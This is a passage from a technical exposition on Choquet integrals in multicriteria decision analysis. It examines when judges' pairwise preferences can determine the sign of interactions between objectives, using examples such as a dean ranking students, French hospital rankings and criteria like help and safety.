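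| Statistics | 13 | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| Languages | 7 | 9 | 7 | 9 |

The dean prefers b to a, and c to d. The mathematics mark is the same within each pair and is the only difference between the pairs, so the reversal violates preferential independence. These two comparisons rule out every additive model, even if the marks are a poor measure of what the dean values.

They are not enough to show which subjects interact, or how. Mayag and Bouyssou use the marks as scores and list nine 2-additive capacities that reproduce both preferences. The interactions in these capacities are:

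| Capacity | Mathematics and statistics | Mathematics and languages | Statistics and languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.63 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 5 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 7 | −0.26 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| 8 | −0.26 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Each pair of subjects interacts positively in some capacities, negatively in others and not at all in at least one. The dean justified the preferences by saying that mathematics and statistics overlap, which would make them substitutes, but they are complements in capacities 3 and 9. Mayag and Bouyssou conclude only that the three interactions cannot all be zero.

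If the capacity is 2-additive, a little more follows. Written with Shapley values and interactions, the two preferences are

$$2(\varphi_L-\varphi_S)-I_{MS}+I_{ML}+2I_{SL}>0,$$
$$2(\varphi_S-\varphi_L)-I_{MS}+I_{ML}-2I_{SL}>0.$$

Adding them gives $I_{ML}>I_{MS}$, so mathematics interacts more positively with languages than with statistics in every 2-additive capacity that fits the dean's preferences, including all nine in the table. This conclusion fails if three-way interactions are allowed. A capacity that assigns 0.6 to mathematics, 0.55 to statistics, 0.75 to the two together and 1 to every set that includes languages also fits, but its interactions are −0.4 for mathematics and languages and −0.2 for mathematics and statistics.

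### Possible and necessary interactions

Mayag and Bouyssou call a positive interaction between two objectives possible if at least one capacity that fits the judge's preferences has it, and necessary if every such capacity does. They define possible and necessary negative and zero interactions in the same way. In their view, only necessary interactions should be interpreted, because the sign of any other depends on which capacity the analyst arbitrarily chooses. This strict standard applies to one pair of objectives at a time. None of the dean's three interactions has a necessary sign, although the order of two of them is fixed under 2-additivity.

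They also prove that a zero interaction is never necessary if the judge has stated only strict preferences. Suppose a capacity $\mu$ fits the preferences and has no interaction between $i$ and $j$. Add a small amount $\varepsilon$ to the pair's Möbius coefficient, then divide all the coefficients by $1+\varepsilon$ so that they still sum to 1. The value of an option $x$ becomes

$$\frac{C_\mu(x)+\varepsilon\min(x_i,x_j)}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

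The division does not affect the ranking. The extra term cannot reverse a preference if it is always smaller than the smallest gap between the values of two options that the judge has compared. Every strict preference leaves a positive gap, so a small enough $\varepsilon$ exists, and the new capacity fits the same preferences with a positive interaction.

In the dean's case, capacity 1 has no interaction between mathematics and statistics. Under it, b leads a by one mark and c leads d by half a mark. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the leads shrink to 0.73 and 0.45 marks, and the interaction rises to 0.09. *On the interpretation of the interaction index between criteria in a Choquet* (Kaldjob Kaldjob, Mayag and Bouyssou, 2022) extends the result to full capacities and to interactions among groups of any size.

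No finite list of strict preferences can therefore prove that two objectives do not interact. The Human Development Index, the United Nations' ranking of countries by life expectancy, education and income, is a good example because its formula is public. Since 2010 the index has been the geometric mean of three scores. Mayag, in *A robust interpretation of criteria interactions*, points out that the logarithm of a geometric mean is a sum, so an additive model gives the same ranking. When he uses the logarithms as scores and adds an interaction of 0.000015 between life expectancy and education, the order of the top ten and bottom ten countries for 2021 does not change. An analyst who knew only the ranking could therefore report an interaction that is not in the formula.

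But an interaction of 0.000015 has no practical importance, and comparisons can prove that an interaction is small. Suppose the judge of help and safety prefers (0.51, 0.51) to (1, 0), and (1, 0) to (0.49, 0.49), and has the same preferences with (0, 1) in place of (1, 0). Each objective's own weight is then between 0.49 and 0.51, so the interaction is between −0.02 and 0.02. Proving that the interaction is exactly zero requires indifference. A judge who is indifferent among (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) gives both objectives a weight of exactly 0.5, so the interaction is zero. Mayag and Bouyssou expect such ties to be rare unless someone designs the options to produce them.

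### Why comparing binary alternatives leaves the sign open

Analysts often ask about binary alternatives, which are satisfactory on some objectives and neutral on the rest. *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria* (Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick, 2008) favours them because they have a clear meaning and, because they are invented, do not provoke emotional answers. The judge must be able to imagine every combination, which may be impossible when objectives are strongly correlated. Rubrics whose criteria are either satisfied or not produce the same kind of option.

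The value of a binary alternative is the weight of the set of objectives it satisfies, so comparisons of binary alternatives reveal only the order of the weights. With two objectives, help and safety, there are four such alternatives. By monotonicity, the one that satisfies neither objective is at the bottom and the one that satisfies both is at the top, so the judge's comparisons add only which of the other two is better. If the judge prefers help, the interaction could still be any value between −1 and 1. For example, weights of 0.2 for help and 0.1 for safety give an interaction of 0.7, while weights of 0.9 and 0.8 give −0.7.

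This problem is general, and Kaldjob Kaldjob, Mayag and Bouyssou (2020) prove half of that claim in *Necessary and Possible Interaction Between Criteria in a General Choquet Integral Model*. They show that a full capacity can represent a list of strict preferences between binary alternatives if and only if the preferences, combined with monotonicity, contain no cycle. When there is no cycle, some capacity that fits the preferences has positive interactions for every pair and larger group of objectives.

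They build this capacity by sorting the sets of objectives into levels. The empty set is on level 0, and every other set is one level above the highest set it has to beat, either because the judge prefers it or because it contains that set. With $n$ objectives and a top level $m$, a set on level $\ell\ge1$ has the weight

$$\mu(S)=\frac{(2n)^{\ell}}{(2n)^{m}}.$$

Suppose clarity is a third objective, and the judge prefers full help alone to full safety alone but prefers safety and clarity together to help and clarity together. Each level then has six times the weight of the one below:

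| Satisfactory on | Level | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Safety alone, or clarity alone | 1 | 0.0008 |
| Help alone | 2 | 0.005 |
| Help and safety, or help and clarity | 3 | 0.028 |
| Safety and clarity | 4 | 0.167 |
| All three | 5 | 1 |

The weights grow so fast that each set's weight exceeds the total weight of all the sets obtained by removing one of its objectives. The objectives are therefore worth much more together than separately. The interaction is 0.41 between help and safety, 0.41 between help and clarity, and 0.56 between safety and clarity.

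The same two preferences also fit a capacity in which every pair is a substitute. It assigns 0.6 to help, 0.55 to safety and 0.5 to clarity. For pairs, it assigns 0.87 to help and safety, 0.88 to help and clarity, and 0.9 to safety and clarity. The pairs' interactions are −0.28, −0.22 and −0.15, in the same order, and the capacity is 2-additive.

This follows from the formula for the interaction index. With two objectives, the index is $\mu(\{i,j\})+\mu(\emptyset)-\mu(\{i\})-\mu(\{j\})$, which adds the weights of the best and worst alternatives and subtracts the other two. With more objectives, the index still adds the best and worst weights. An analyst can therefore change its sign without changing the order of the weights, making it positive by lowering every weight except the highest or negative by raising every weight except the lowest.

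Two rescalings do this for any full capacity that fits strict preferences. Let $t$ be a number between 0 and 1. If we multiply the weight of every set except the full one by $t$, the interaction of each pair changes from $I_{ij}$ to

$$t\,I_{ij}+\frac{1-t}{n-1},$$

which is positive when $t$ is small. If we instead replace the weight of every non-empty set by $1-t(1-\mu(S))$, the interaction becomes

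$$t\,I_{ij}-\frac{1-t}{n-1},$$

which is negative when $t$ is small. Strict comparisons of binary alternatives therefore never determine the sign of an interaction between two objectives if the analyst allows a full capacity.

With three or more objectives, these rescalings introduce interactions among groups larger than pairs, so they do not settle the 2-additive case. For that case, Mayag and Bouyssou prove that a negative interaction is never necessary if the judge states only strict preferences between binary alternatives that are satisfactory on at most two objectives. They do not prove the same for positive interactions, and they warn against assuming it.

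### What the order of binary alternatives does reveal

The judge of help, safety and clarity reversed the order of help and safety when clarity was added, which violates preferential independence. Call help objective 1, safety objective 2 and clarity objective 3, and write $\mu_{23}$ for the weight of objectives 2 and 3 together. In a 2-additive capacity,

$$I_{23}-I_{13}=(\mu_{23}-\mu_{13})+(\mu_1-\mu_2).$$

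The judge's preferences make both brackets positive, so clarity interacts more positively with safety than with help. We can infer this from the order of the weights because the best and worst alternatives cancel when we subtract one interaction from the other. With three objectives, the equation also holds for a full capacity. With four or more, a full capacity can contain interactions with other objectives that reverse the result.

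A comparison of Shapley values also avoids the problem. Mayag and Tchantcho (2020), in *The Necessary and Possible Importance Relation Among Criteria in a 2-Additive Choquet*, say that one objective is necessarily more important than another if it has the higher Shapley value in every capacity that fits. They use a ranking of French hospitals for weight-loss surgery, with four objectives:

1. activity, the number of operations in a year;
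2. notoriety, the percentage of patients who come from another administrative department;
3. average length of stay, where shorter is better;
4. technicality, the use of modern techniques rather than obsolete ones.

A group of specialists stated four preferences between pairs of real hospitals. No weighted sum fits them, but Mayag and Tchantcho give five 2-additive capacities that do. Activity is more important than notoriety in three of these and less important in the other two.

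Two comparisons of binary alternatives settle the question. The specialists prefer a hospital that is satisfactory on activity and length of stay to one that is satisfactory on notoriety and technicality. They also prefer activity and technicality to notoriety and length of stay. In a 2-additive capacity, the difference between two Shapley values is

$$\varphi_1-\varphi_2=\frac12\Bigl[(4-n)(\mu_1-\mu_2)+\sum_{k\ne1,2}(\mu_{1k}-\mu_{2k})\Bigr].$$

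With four objectives the first term disappears, which leaves half of $(\mu_{13}-\mu_{24})+(\mu_{14}-\mu_{23})$. Both brackets are positive, so activity is necessarily more important, even if the specialists prefer notoriety alone to activity alone. A preference for activity alone would raise activity's relative importance with three objectives but lower it with five or more, where the dominant effect is that a higher weight alone means weaker interactions for given pair weights.

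### Ties between binary alternatives

A judge's indifference between two answers can determine the sign of an interaction. If a fully helpful but unsafe answer is just as good as one that is both fully helpful and fully safe, but safety alone is better than nothing, the interaction equals minus the weight of safety and must be negative. For 2-additive capacities, Mayag and Bouyssou prove that comparisons of binary alternatives make a negative interaction necessary only when the judge is indifferent to adding one objective to another, although the comparisons imply that the added objective has some value alone.

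Kaldjob Kaldjob and colleagues extend their result on full capacities to preferences that include indifferences. If the judge's answers do not make the fully satisfactory option equal to one that lacks an objective, some capacity that fits the answers still has only positive interactions. They prove that this condition is also necessary with up to five objectives, and conjecture the same for six or more.

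*On the robustness of the sign of nonadditivity index in a Choquet* (Kaldjob Kaldjob, Mayag and Bouyssou, 2022), a companion paper by the same three researchers, studies a simpler measure that compares a set's weight only with the weights of its parts. For a pair it is $\mu_{ij}-\mu_i-\mu_j$, which equals the interaction index if there are only two objectives or if the capacity is 2-additive. To make it negative, the researchers assign the non-empty sets weights of 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on up the levels, with 1 at the top, so that the separate weights of any two objectives add up to more than 1. This works unless the judge's answers make one of the two objectives worth nothing alone. A positive value is possible unless one of the two objectives alone is as good as both together.

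Mayag and Bouyssou apply these ideas to an earlier study of the hospital ranking, in which the experts gave five answers about binary alternatives:

- activity and length of stay together are better than notoriety and technicality together;
- activity alone is better than notoriety and length of stay together;
- activity alone is as good as activity and length of stay together;
- technicality alone is better than notoriety alone;
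- activity and technicality together are better than length of stay and technicality together.

The fitted capacity had an interaction of 0.7 between activity and notoriety and −0.1 between activity and length of stay. The original study called the first pair complementary and the second redundant, but Mayag and Bouyssou find that the answers justify neither description. The interaction between activity and notoriety could even be negative, because the five answers also fit weights of 0.6 for activity, 0.1 for notoriety, 0 for length of stay and 0.3 for technicality, with interactions of −0.05 between activity and notoriety, 0.05 between activity and technicality, and 0 between every other pair.

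The interaction of −0.1 is better supported. The experts were indifferent between activity alone and activity with a short stay, so the interaction between the two cannot be positive under a 2-additive capacity. It can be zero only if a short stay has no value alone. If the experts had also said that a short stay alone is better than nothing, the interaction would have had to be negative. Under a full capacity, it could still be positive if the pair had a higher joint value in hospitals that are also satisfactory on other objectives. The restriction to pairs would therefore have helped determine the sign.

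### Intermediate scores

We also cannot use binary alternatives to determine which formula is right, because the Choquet integral and the multilinear model agree on all of them. Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick note that the product in the multilinear model could be replaced by any operation that gives the same results on zeros and ones. The judge has to compare options with intermediate scores to tell the formulas apart.

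Such options can also determine the sign of an interaction with very few comparisons. Mayag and Bouyssou give an example that Patrice Perny suggested to them, in which a judge prefers both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5). In the Choquet integral, the balanced option is worth half the weight of the pair, so each objective alone must be worth more than half that weight, and the interaction must be negative. The opposite preferences would make it positive.

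The multilinear model also gives a negative interaction in this example. If the two objectives have weights $a$ and $b$, the balanced option is worth $0.25+0.25(a+b)$, and both $a$ and $b$ must exceed this. Adding the two inequalities gives $a+b>1$, so the interaction is negative.

The result depends more heavily on the scores. If the balanced option should have been scored (0.2, 0.2), the judge's preferences would require only that $a$ and $b$ exceed 0.2, and a weighted sum with equal weights would fit them. The comparisons show that the objectives are substitutes only if 0.5 is at least halfway from neutral to fully satisfactory on each objective.

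### Testing for a necessary interaction

For comparisons of any other kind, an analyst can test the sign by linear programming. Mayag and Bouyssou do this in three steps, with the unknown capacity as the variables:

1. Allow the capacity to violate the judge's preferences and minimise the total violation. If the minimum is above zero, no 2-additive capacity fits.
2. If it is zero, forbid violations and maximise the smallest margin, as in the maximum margin method. If the largest possible margin is zero, no 2-additive capacity fits.
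3. If the margin is positive, add the constraint $I_{ij}\ge0$ and maximise it again. If the constraints now conflict, or the margin falls to zero, the interaction is necessarily negative. The constraint $I_{ij}\le0$ tests for a necessary positive interaction in the same way.

The proofs don't fix a minimum margin in advance, because a failure could then mean either that the preferences conflict or that the margin is too large.

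For the dean's preferences, the largest margin is 0.667 of a mark if the interaction between mathematics and statistics is zero or more, and 1 mark if it is zero or less. Both margins are positive, so neither sign is necessary. A threshold can change this result even though the dean's choices stay the same. If the analyst counted only differences of at least 0.7 of a mark as preferences, no 2-additive capacity with a zero or positive interaction would fit, and under the test, mathematics and statistics would count as necessarily substitutes.

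Kaldjob Kaldjob and colleagues extend the test to full capacities and to groups of any size. The programme has 1,022 unknown weights and 5,110 monotonicity constraints with 10 objectives, and 4,094 weights and 24,564 constraints with 12. They consider this manageable for ordinary software, since few decision problems have more than 12 objectives. The companion paper adapts the test to its simpler measure, using a singing contest judged on choreography, singing and music. For the three objectives together, the measure is 0.3 under one capacity that fits the jury's two strict preferences and one indifference, and −0.2 under another, so the jury's answers do not determine its sign either.

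### Asking how strong a preference is

Binary alternatives would be much more informative if the judge could also compare the differences between them. The interaction between help and safety is positive exactly when adding safety improves a fully helpful answer more than it improves an unhelpful one, so a judge who can say which improvement is bigger gives the sign of the interaction directly.

Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick assume that people can give even more detail, for example that one difference in attractiveness is twice as large as another. If the worst binary alternative is scored 0 and the best 1, enough of these ratios determine the weight of every set. They suggest collecting the ratios with MACBETH, an established method of questioning people about differences in attractiveness.

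Mayag and Bouyssou use only preferences and indifferences. They agree that knowing how strong the preferences are would remove some of the ambiguity, but say it is not clear how to obtain this information reliably. They also report Christophe Labreuche's objection that many real decision makers are comfortable stating how strongly they prefer one familiar option to another. These people may still answer inaccurately, and none of the proofs tests whether they do. Repeated choices may provide similar information without asking directly, if people choose more consistently when the difference between two options is larger.

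## Proofs about unlimited data when the scoring scales are unknown

The proofs so far assume that the scores are known and only the capacity is unknown. In practice, someone has to choose the value functions that produce the scores, and a wrong choice can change the sign of an interaction.

Suppose help and safety each have a worst, a middle and a best level, with scores of 0, $m$ and 1. A judge prefers an answer with middling help and middling safety to either of the one-sided answers, which combine the best level on one objective with the worst on the other. The middling answer is worth $m$ under every capacity. If help alone has weight $a$ and safety alone has weight $b$, both must be below $m$, so

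$$I=1-a-b>1-2m.$$

If the middle level scores 0.5, the interaction must be positive. If it scores 0.7, weights of 0.6 and 0.6 also fit, with an interaction of −0.2, and so do weights of 0.5 and 0.5, with no interaction. In this last case the judge has diminishing returns, because moving from the worst level to the middle brings 70% of the value of each objective, and moving from the middle to the best brings the remaining 30%. An analyst who assumed a middle score of 0.5 would mistake these diminishing returns for complementarity.

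More comparisons of the same kind do not help. *Using Choquet integral in Machine Learning*, by Bouyssou, Couceiro and colleagues, considers a finite set of options with two objectives, in which no option is at least as good as another on both. It proves that a Choquet integral can reproduce any ranking of such a set if the analyst is free to choose the value functions. The proof uses a weight of 1/3 for each objective, which gives an interaction of 1/3, but the same construction works with any two weights strictly between 0 and 1, so the interaction could be anything between −1 and 1. No two options in the set share a level on either objective, so the analyst can adjust each option's scores almost independently of the others. The risky, cautious and balanced answers form such a set, and without trustworthy scores their ranking gives no information about interaction.

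### How comparisons can reveal a scale

The judge has to compare options that combine the same levels in different ways. Take the original judge, who gives help alone a weight of 0.3 and safety alone a weight of 0.4. In each row below, the second answer has more help and less safety than the first:

| First answer (help, safety) | Second answer (help, safety) | Judge's preference |
|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.16) | (0.74, 0.10) | Indifferent |
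| (0.60, 0.46) | (0.74, 0.40) | Indifferent |
| (0.20, 0.16) | (0.34, 0.10) | Indifferent |
| (0.20, 0.46) | (0.34, 0.40) | Second |

If the numbers are only labels for levels, the top two rows imply that in an additive model the two drops in safety lower the total value by the same amount, since the same gain in help makes up for each. The third row implies that a gain in help from 0.20 to 0.34 makes up for the smaller-numbered drop. That gain should then exactly make up for the other drop too, but the judge strictly prefers the second answer in the last row. No additive model fits these four preferences, whatever the value functions, because they violate a rule called triple cancellation. The dean's reversal also ruled out every additive model, but it needed three objectives, while this test works with two.

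The same comparisons can show which levels of help and safety match, meaning that they satisfy the judge equally. For this judge, a unit of help is worth 0.6 when help is the lower score and 0.3 when it is the higher one. If we hold help fixed and raise safety, the weight of help jumps from 0.3 to 0.6 when safety reaches the matching level. *An axiomatization of the Choquet integral in the context of multiple criteria* (Labreuche, 2018) uses this jump as the central axiom of a proof and calls it "Commensurability Through Interaction". We can distinguish the jump from a bend in the value function for help, because the bend would stay at the same level of help whatever the level of safety. If the weights of help and safety summed to 1, there would be no jump, and we could not match the two scales from the judge's choices.

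### What the preference order determines

Timonin (2015), in *Axiomatization of the Choquet integral for 2-dimensional heterogeneous product sets*, asks what follows from the preference order alone. He assumes a complete and error-free ranking of all combinations of levels, including ties, with no gaps between levels. His main axiom requires that, from any option, triple cancellation holds throughout at least one of two directions, either towards more help with less safety or towards less help with more safety. A Choquet integral meets this condition because one of the two directions never crosses the line where the scores are equal.

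Under this and eight further axioms, a Choquet integral represents the ranking. How much of it is unique depends on the weights:

| Weights of the two objectives alone | What the ranking determines |
|---|---|
| Both between 0 and 1, not summing to 1 | The capacity, and both value functions up to a shared unit and zero point |
| One equal to 0 or 1, the other in between | The capacity, the spacing of some levels and only the order of the rest |
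| Both 0 or both 1 | The capacity and which levels match, but not their spacing |
| Both between 0 and 1, summing to 1 | Each value function up to its own unit and zero point, but not the weights |

The last row is the weighted sum. Its capacity is not unique when the value functions are free, although the 2015 theorem states that it is unique in this case too. The sum 0.5 × help + 0.5 × safety equals 0.6 × (0.83 × help) + 0.4 × (1.25 × safety), apart from rounding, so weights of 0.6 and 0.4 with rescaled scores give the same ranking.

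In the middle-level example, unlimited comparisons can therefore settle whether an interaction or diminishing returns explains the preference for the middling answer. If the judge violates triple cancellation and a Choquet integral fits, only one capacity fits, and its interaction is positive or negative. If the judge never violates triple cancellation, diminishing returns explain the preference. But the options must cover both sides of the line of equal scores. If every answer in the data is more helpful than it is safe, the judge's choices follow a single weighted sum, and a real interaction can't be detected.

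### Interaction groups

With more objectives, some pairs may interact while others do not. *Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets* (Timonin, 2016) counts two objectives as interacting if triple cancellation fails for them somewhere while the other objectives stay fixed. An interaction group contains all the objectives connected by chains of interacting pairs. For example, help and clarity belong to the same group if each interacts with safety, even if they do not interact with each other.

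Every Möbius coefficient of a set that spans two groups is zero, so the Choquet integral is a sum of separate integrals, one for each group. The groups have no common scale. The analyst can multiply all the scores in a group by a positive number and divide its coefficients by the same number without changing any preference. After normalisation, the new coefficients are

$$m'(B)=\frac{\alpha_{B}\,m(B)}{\sum_{C}\alpha_{C}\,m(C)},$$

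where the positive factor $\alpha$ must be the same for all sets in one group but can differ between groups. If there is only one group, the factor cancels and the capacity is unique. If every objective is its own group, the model is additive and the weights are arbitrary.

Suppose that help interacts with safety and clarity interacts with brevity, but there is no interaction across these pairs. The Möbius coefficients are 0.15 for help, 0.2 for safety and 0.15 for the two together, then 0.2 for clarity, 0.2 for brevity and 0.1 for the two together. The second column below comes from halving all clarity and brevity scores and doubling their coefficients before normalising:

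| | Original capacity | Rescaled capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of help | 0.225 | 0.150 |
| Importance of safety | 0.275 | 0.183 |
| Importance of clarity | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| Importance of brevity | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| Interaction of help and safety | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| Interaction of clarity and brevity | 0.100 | 0.133 |
| Interaction of safety and clarity | 0 | 0 |

Both models rank all options identically, but safety is more important than clarity in one and less important in the other. Importance is therefore comparable only within a group, where the ratio of help to safety stays at 9 to 11. The same is true of the sizes of interactions. Rescaling never changes their signs, because it multiplies each coefficient by a positive number. The index across groups stays at zero because all the coefficients used to compute it are zero.

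The theorem requires overlapping scales, meaning that each group must have at least two different points at which the levels of all the objectives match. If the worst level of one objective satisfies the judge more than the best level of another, the capacity is no longer unique. Timonin describes the overlap requirement as a simplifying assumption that he was still trying to remove.

### A study of hotel ratings

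*Choquet integral in decision analysis* (Timonin, 2018) applies these results to Li, Law and colleagues' 2012 study of TripAdvisor reviews. Reviewers had given each hotel an overall mark and one to five stars for features such as price and location. The study sorted the reviewers into groups such as American businessmen and European families, fitted a 2-additive capacity to each group's ratings, and used the Shapley values and interaction indices to describe what each group wanted.

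Timonin objects that this treats the stars as a common scale. It assumes that four stars for location satisfy a guest exactly as much as four stars for cleanliness, and that going from one star to two is worth as much as going from four to five. He grants that reviewers may have some general scale of satisfaction in mind, but sees no real evidence for it, and the stars may only rank hotels within each feature.

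When the steps between stars are assumed equal, three stars score 0.5. If guests prefer a hotel with three stars for both location and cleanliness to one with five stars for either and one star for the other, the fitted model will make the two features complements. But if guests regard three stars as good enough, and the true score is 0.7, the features may not interact at all. Timonin's criticism shows that the ratings cannot support the study's interactions without the assumption of equal steps, but not that the interactions are wrong. He also notes that an arbitrary capacity need not harm predictions.

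### Why joint fitting is hard

An analyst could avoid the assumption by fitting the value functions and the capacity together. Each preference is a linear inequality in the capacity when the scores are known, but otherwise the inequality contains products of unknown weights and unknown scores. The set of models that fit is then generally not convex, so the average of two models that fit may not fit.

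Suppose the judge prefers an answer known to score 0.3 on both objectives to one with middling help and the worst safety. The second answer is worth $am$, the weight on help times the middle help score, so the preference requires $am<0.3$. A weight of 0.9 and a middle score of 0.3 satisfy this, as do a weight of 0.3 and a middle score of 0.9, since both products are 0.27. Averaging the two solutions gives a weight and a middle score of 0.6 each, and their product of 0.36 violates the preference.

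Without convexity, a solver can stop at a model that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists elsewhere. Failure to find a fit then does not prove that none exists, so the linear programmes that test for a necessary interaction do not work here. Additive models do not have this problem because each weight can be absorbed into its value function, which leaves a linear programme. Timonin found only a few attempts at joint fitting for the Choquet integral in the literature, all with heuristic methods and small examples.

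### Trees of Choquet integrals

Bresson, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Identifiability of Hierarchical Decision Models*, reach a more favourable conclusion for a larger class of models. A hierarchical Choquet integral combines small groups of objectives into intermediate scores, then combines those scores until one overall value remains. For a house buyer, closeness to a main road, public transport and the city centre might combine into an accessibility score. The tree in their example has seven objectives and 24 capacity values, compared with 128 for a single capacity over all seven.

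Their first theorem assumes that the tree is given, that each value function is continuous and runs from 0 to 1, at least in the limit, and that no objective is useless. The value functions need not be monotone, so a buyer may prefer a main road that is neither too near nor too far. If two such models with the same tree give the same overall value to every option, they have the same value functions and the same capacity at every node.

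The proof works down from the top of the tree:

1. If the two models agreed on no best level, or no worst level, for some branch, their overall values would differ for some option. Each branch therefore has options that score 1 in both models and options that score 0 in both.
2. Put all branches except one at 0 or 1, in a combination to which the remaining branch adds weight. The overall value is then a straight-line function of that branch's score. The branch's scores in the two models can differ only in unit and zero point, and since both scores run from 0 to 1, they are equal.
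3. Put every branch at 0 or 1. The overall value is then the weight of the branches at 1, which gives the capacity at the top node.
4. Repeat the argument inside each branch.

In the middle-level example, the second step would give the score directly. If an answer with the best help and the worst safety is worth 0.3 overall, and one with the middle level of help and the worst safety is worth 0.21, then the middle level of help scores 0.21/0.3 = 0.7.

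A further theorem recovers the tree itself, if the value functions are also piecewise smooth. The proof looks at the boundaries where the formula for the overall value changes. Suppose clarity and brevity combine into readability, which then combines with safety:

$$\text{readability}=\tfrac12\bigl(\text{clarity}+\min(\text{clarity},\text{brevity})\bigr),$$
$$\text{overall}=\tfrac12\bigl(\text{safety}+\min(\text{safety},\text{readability})\bigr).$$

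The formula changes where clarity equals brevity, where clarity equals safety, and where the average of clarity and brevity equals safety. Clarity and brevity are on the same side of the last equation, so they must belong to the same branch. Bresson and colleagues give an algorithm that links objectives that are on the same side of any such equation, treats each linked set as a branch, and repeats the process within each branch.

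Two kinds of node defeat this method. One is a node that is even partly additive. The expression

$$\tfrac12\min(\text{help},\text{safety})+\tfrac12\min(\text{clarity},\text{brevity})$$

could be a single capacity on four objectives, or it could be the average of two intermediate scores, each of which is a minimum. The overall values are identical, but the interaction between help and safety is 0.5 in the single capacity and 1 in the small node. Labreuche, in *Towards the Use of Decision Models (Hierarchy of Choquet Integrals)*, points out that an ordinary weighted sum has the same problem, since an average of four scores is also an average of two averages.

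The other case is a node that simply takes the minimum of its inputs. If readability is the lower of clarity and brevity, and the overall value is ½ safety + ½ min(safety, readability), we can delete the readability node and write the same value as ½ safety + ½ min(safety, clarity, brevity). The interaction between clarity and brevity is 1 in the original tree but 0.25 in the single capacity that replaces it. To exclude these cases, the theorem requires that nonzero Möbius coefficients connect all the inputs of every node, and that every node has at least two such coefficients.

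### Why the theorems do not conflict

The first theorem of Bresson and colleagues also covers additive nodes, so it implies that the weights of an ordinary weighted sum are unique, whereas Timonin's result implies that they are arbitrary. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about the value functions and the data.

For a weighted sum, the requirement that value functions run from 0 to 1 alone explains the difference. The two versions above, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.6 and 0.4, give the same overall values, so even numerical data could not separate them. But the second version violates this requirement of the theorem, because its help scores stop at 0.83 and its safety scores rise to 1.25. When both scales must run from 0 to 1, a sufficiently rich ranking would determine the weights without numerical data.

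When the overall value is the lower of the two scores, the ranking of options cannot determine the spacing of the levels, because squaring both value functions leaves the ranking unchanged. Squaring does change the overall values, so those values give information about the spacing that the ranking does not. An error-free judge who only compares options does not provide them. They would have to come from ratings or, under further assumptions, from how often a judge makes each choice.

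For an objective that interacts with no other, calling its worst level 0 and its best level 1 is a convention. Its weight then measures the value of moving from the worst level to the best, so the weight changes if the analyst widens the range of levels under study. For objectives that interact, however, giving both worst levels the same score is a claim that the judge finds the worst level of help exactly as bad as the worst level of safety. Comparisons can contradict this claim, because if it is false, the jumps in the weights would occur at the wrong levels.

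### For and against common scales

Most studies assume a common scale, although *Conjoint Measurement and the Sugeno Integral* describes the precise content of this assumption as "difficult to analyze and test". The assumption is useful because it keeps the fitting problem convex and makes the capacity unique under unlimited data, even if some objectives do not interact. Timonin accepts this point and adds that the assumption also makes importance comparable across all objectives.

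Some psychological evidence also supports this. In experiments since the 1950s, people have matched the intensity of sensations as different as loudness and colour. Timonin repeats Daniel Kahneman's question of how tall a man is if he is as tall as a girl who learned to read at four was precocious. People can answer, perhaps because they know roughly how unusual each quality is. But a judge who can match levels when asked may not use the same matching when choosing between options, and that matching may not agree with the scores in a data set.

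The assumption can prevent a model from representing reasonable preferences. In a variant of the dean's problem from Bouyssou and colleagues, students have marks in mathematics, statistics and languages, in that order. The dean prefers (14, 15, 8) to (14, 16, 7), but (9, 16, 7) to (9, 15, 8). All four students have their highest mark in statistics and their lowest in languages, so no Choquet integral of the raw marks can reproduce both preferences. But if a 14 in mathematics satisfies the dean as much as a 16 in statistics, and the other marks keep their values, both preferences fit a capacity that assigns 0.6 to mathematics alone, to statistics alone and to the two together.

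Even when the value functions can be chosen freely, the model cannot fit every set of comparisons. Bouyssou and colleagues also construct a counterexample of eleven comparisons, in which the judge's choice between two fixed pairs of scores reverses every time a third objective improves. The four fixed scores divide the third objective's scale into at most five intervals, so at least three consecutive levels of that objective fall in the same interval. The weights are constant within an interval, so the preference can reverse only once there, but three consecutive levels require two reversals.

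The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on the data. With a few dozen comparisons, free value functions may not determine even the sign of an interaction, while a common scale can determine it by assumption. An analyst who assumes a common scale can at least check how much the result depends on it. In the middle-level example, the preference for the middling answer proves complementarity only if the middle level scores 0.5 or less, so it helps to ask the judge whether the middle level is more than halfway to the best.

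## What noisy comparisons reveal that error-free ones do not

People who compare the same two answers twice sometimes choose differently. The proofs above rule out such reversals, but reversals can be informative, because people probably change their minds more often when two answers are close in value. If a statistical model describes that tendency correctly, the frequency of reversals measures the gap between the values.

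### A Bradley–Terry model with a Choquet integral

Fallah Tehrani, Cheng and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monotone Nonlinear Models using the Choquet Integral*, put the integral inside logistic regression, a standard model of yes-or-no outcomes. The log-odds of a yes equal the gap between an option's Choquet integral and a threshold, multiplied by a sensitivity parameter. Their model concerns decisions about single options. The version for pairs, derived here, replaces the threshold with the value of the other option:

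$$\log\frac{P(x\succ y)}{P(y\succ x)}=\beta\bigl(C_\mu(x)-C_\mu(y)\bigr)=\sum_{A\subseteq N}\theta(A)\Bigl(\min_{i\in A}x_i-\min_{i\in A}y_i\Bigr),\qquad \theta(A)=\beta\,m(A).$$

The log-odds are linear in the products $\theta(A)$, so the analyst can estimate these without separating $\beta$ from the Möbius coefficients. The coefficients sum to 1, so the products sum to $\beta$, and dividing each product by $\beta$ gives $m(A)$. If the judge chose $x_k$ over $y_k$ in the $k$th comparison, the best estimate maximises the log-likelihood

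$$\sum_k\log\sigma\Bigl(\sum_{A}\theta(A)\bigl(\min_{i\in A}x_{k,i}-\min_{i\in A}y_{k,i}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

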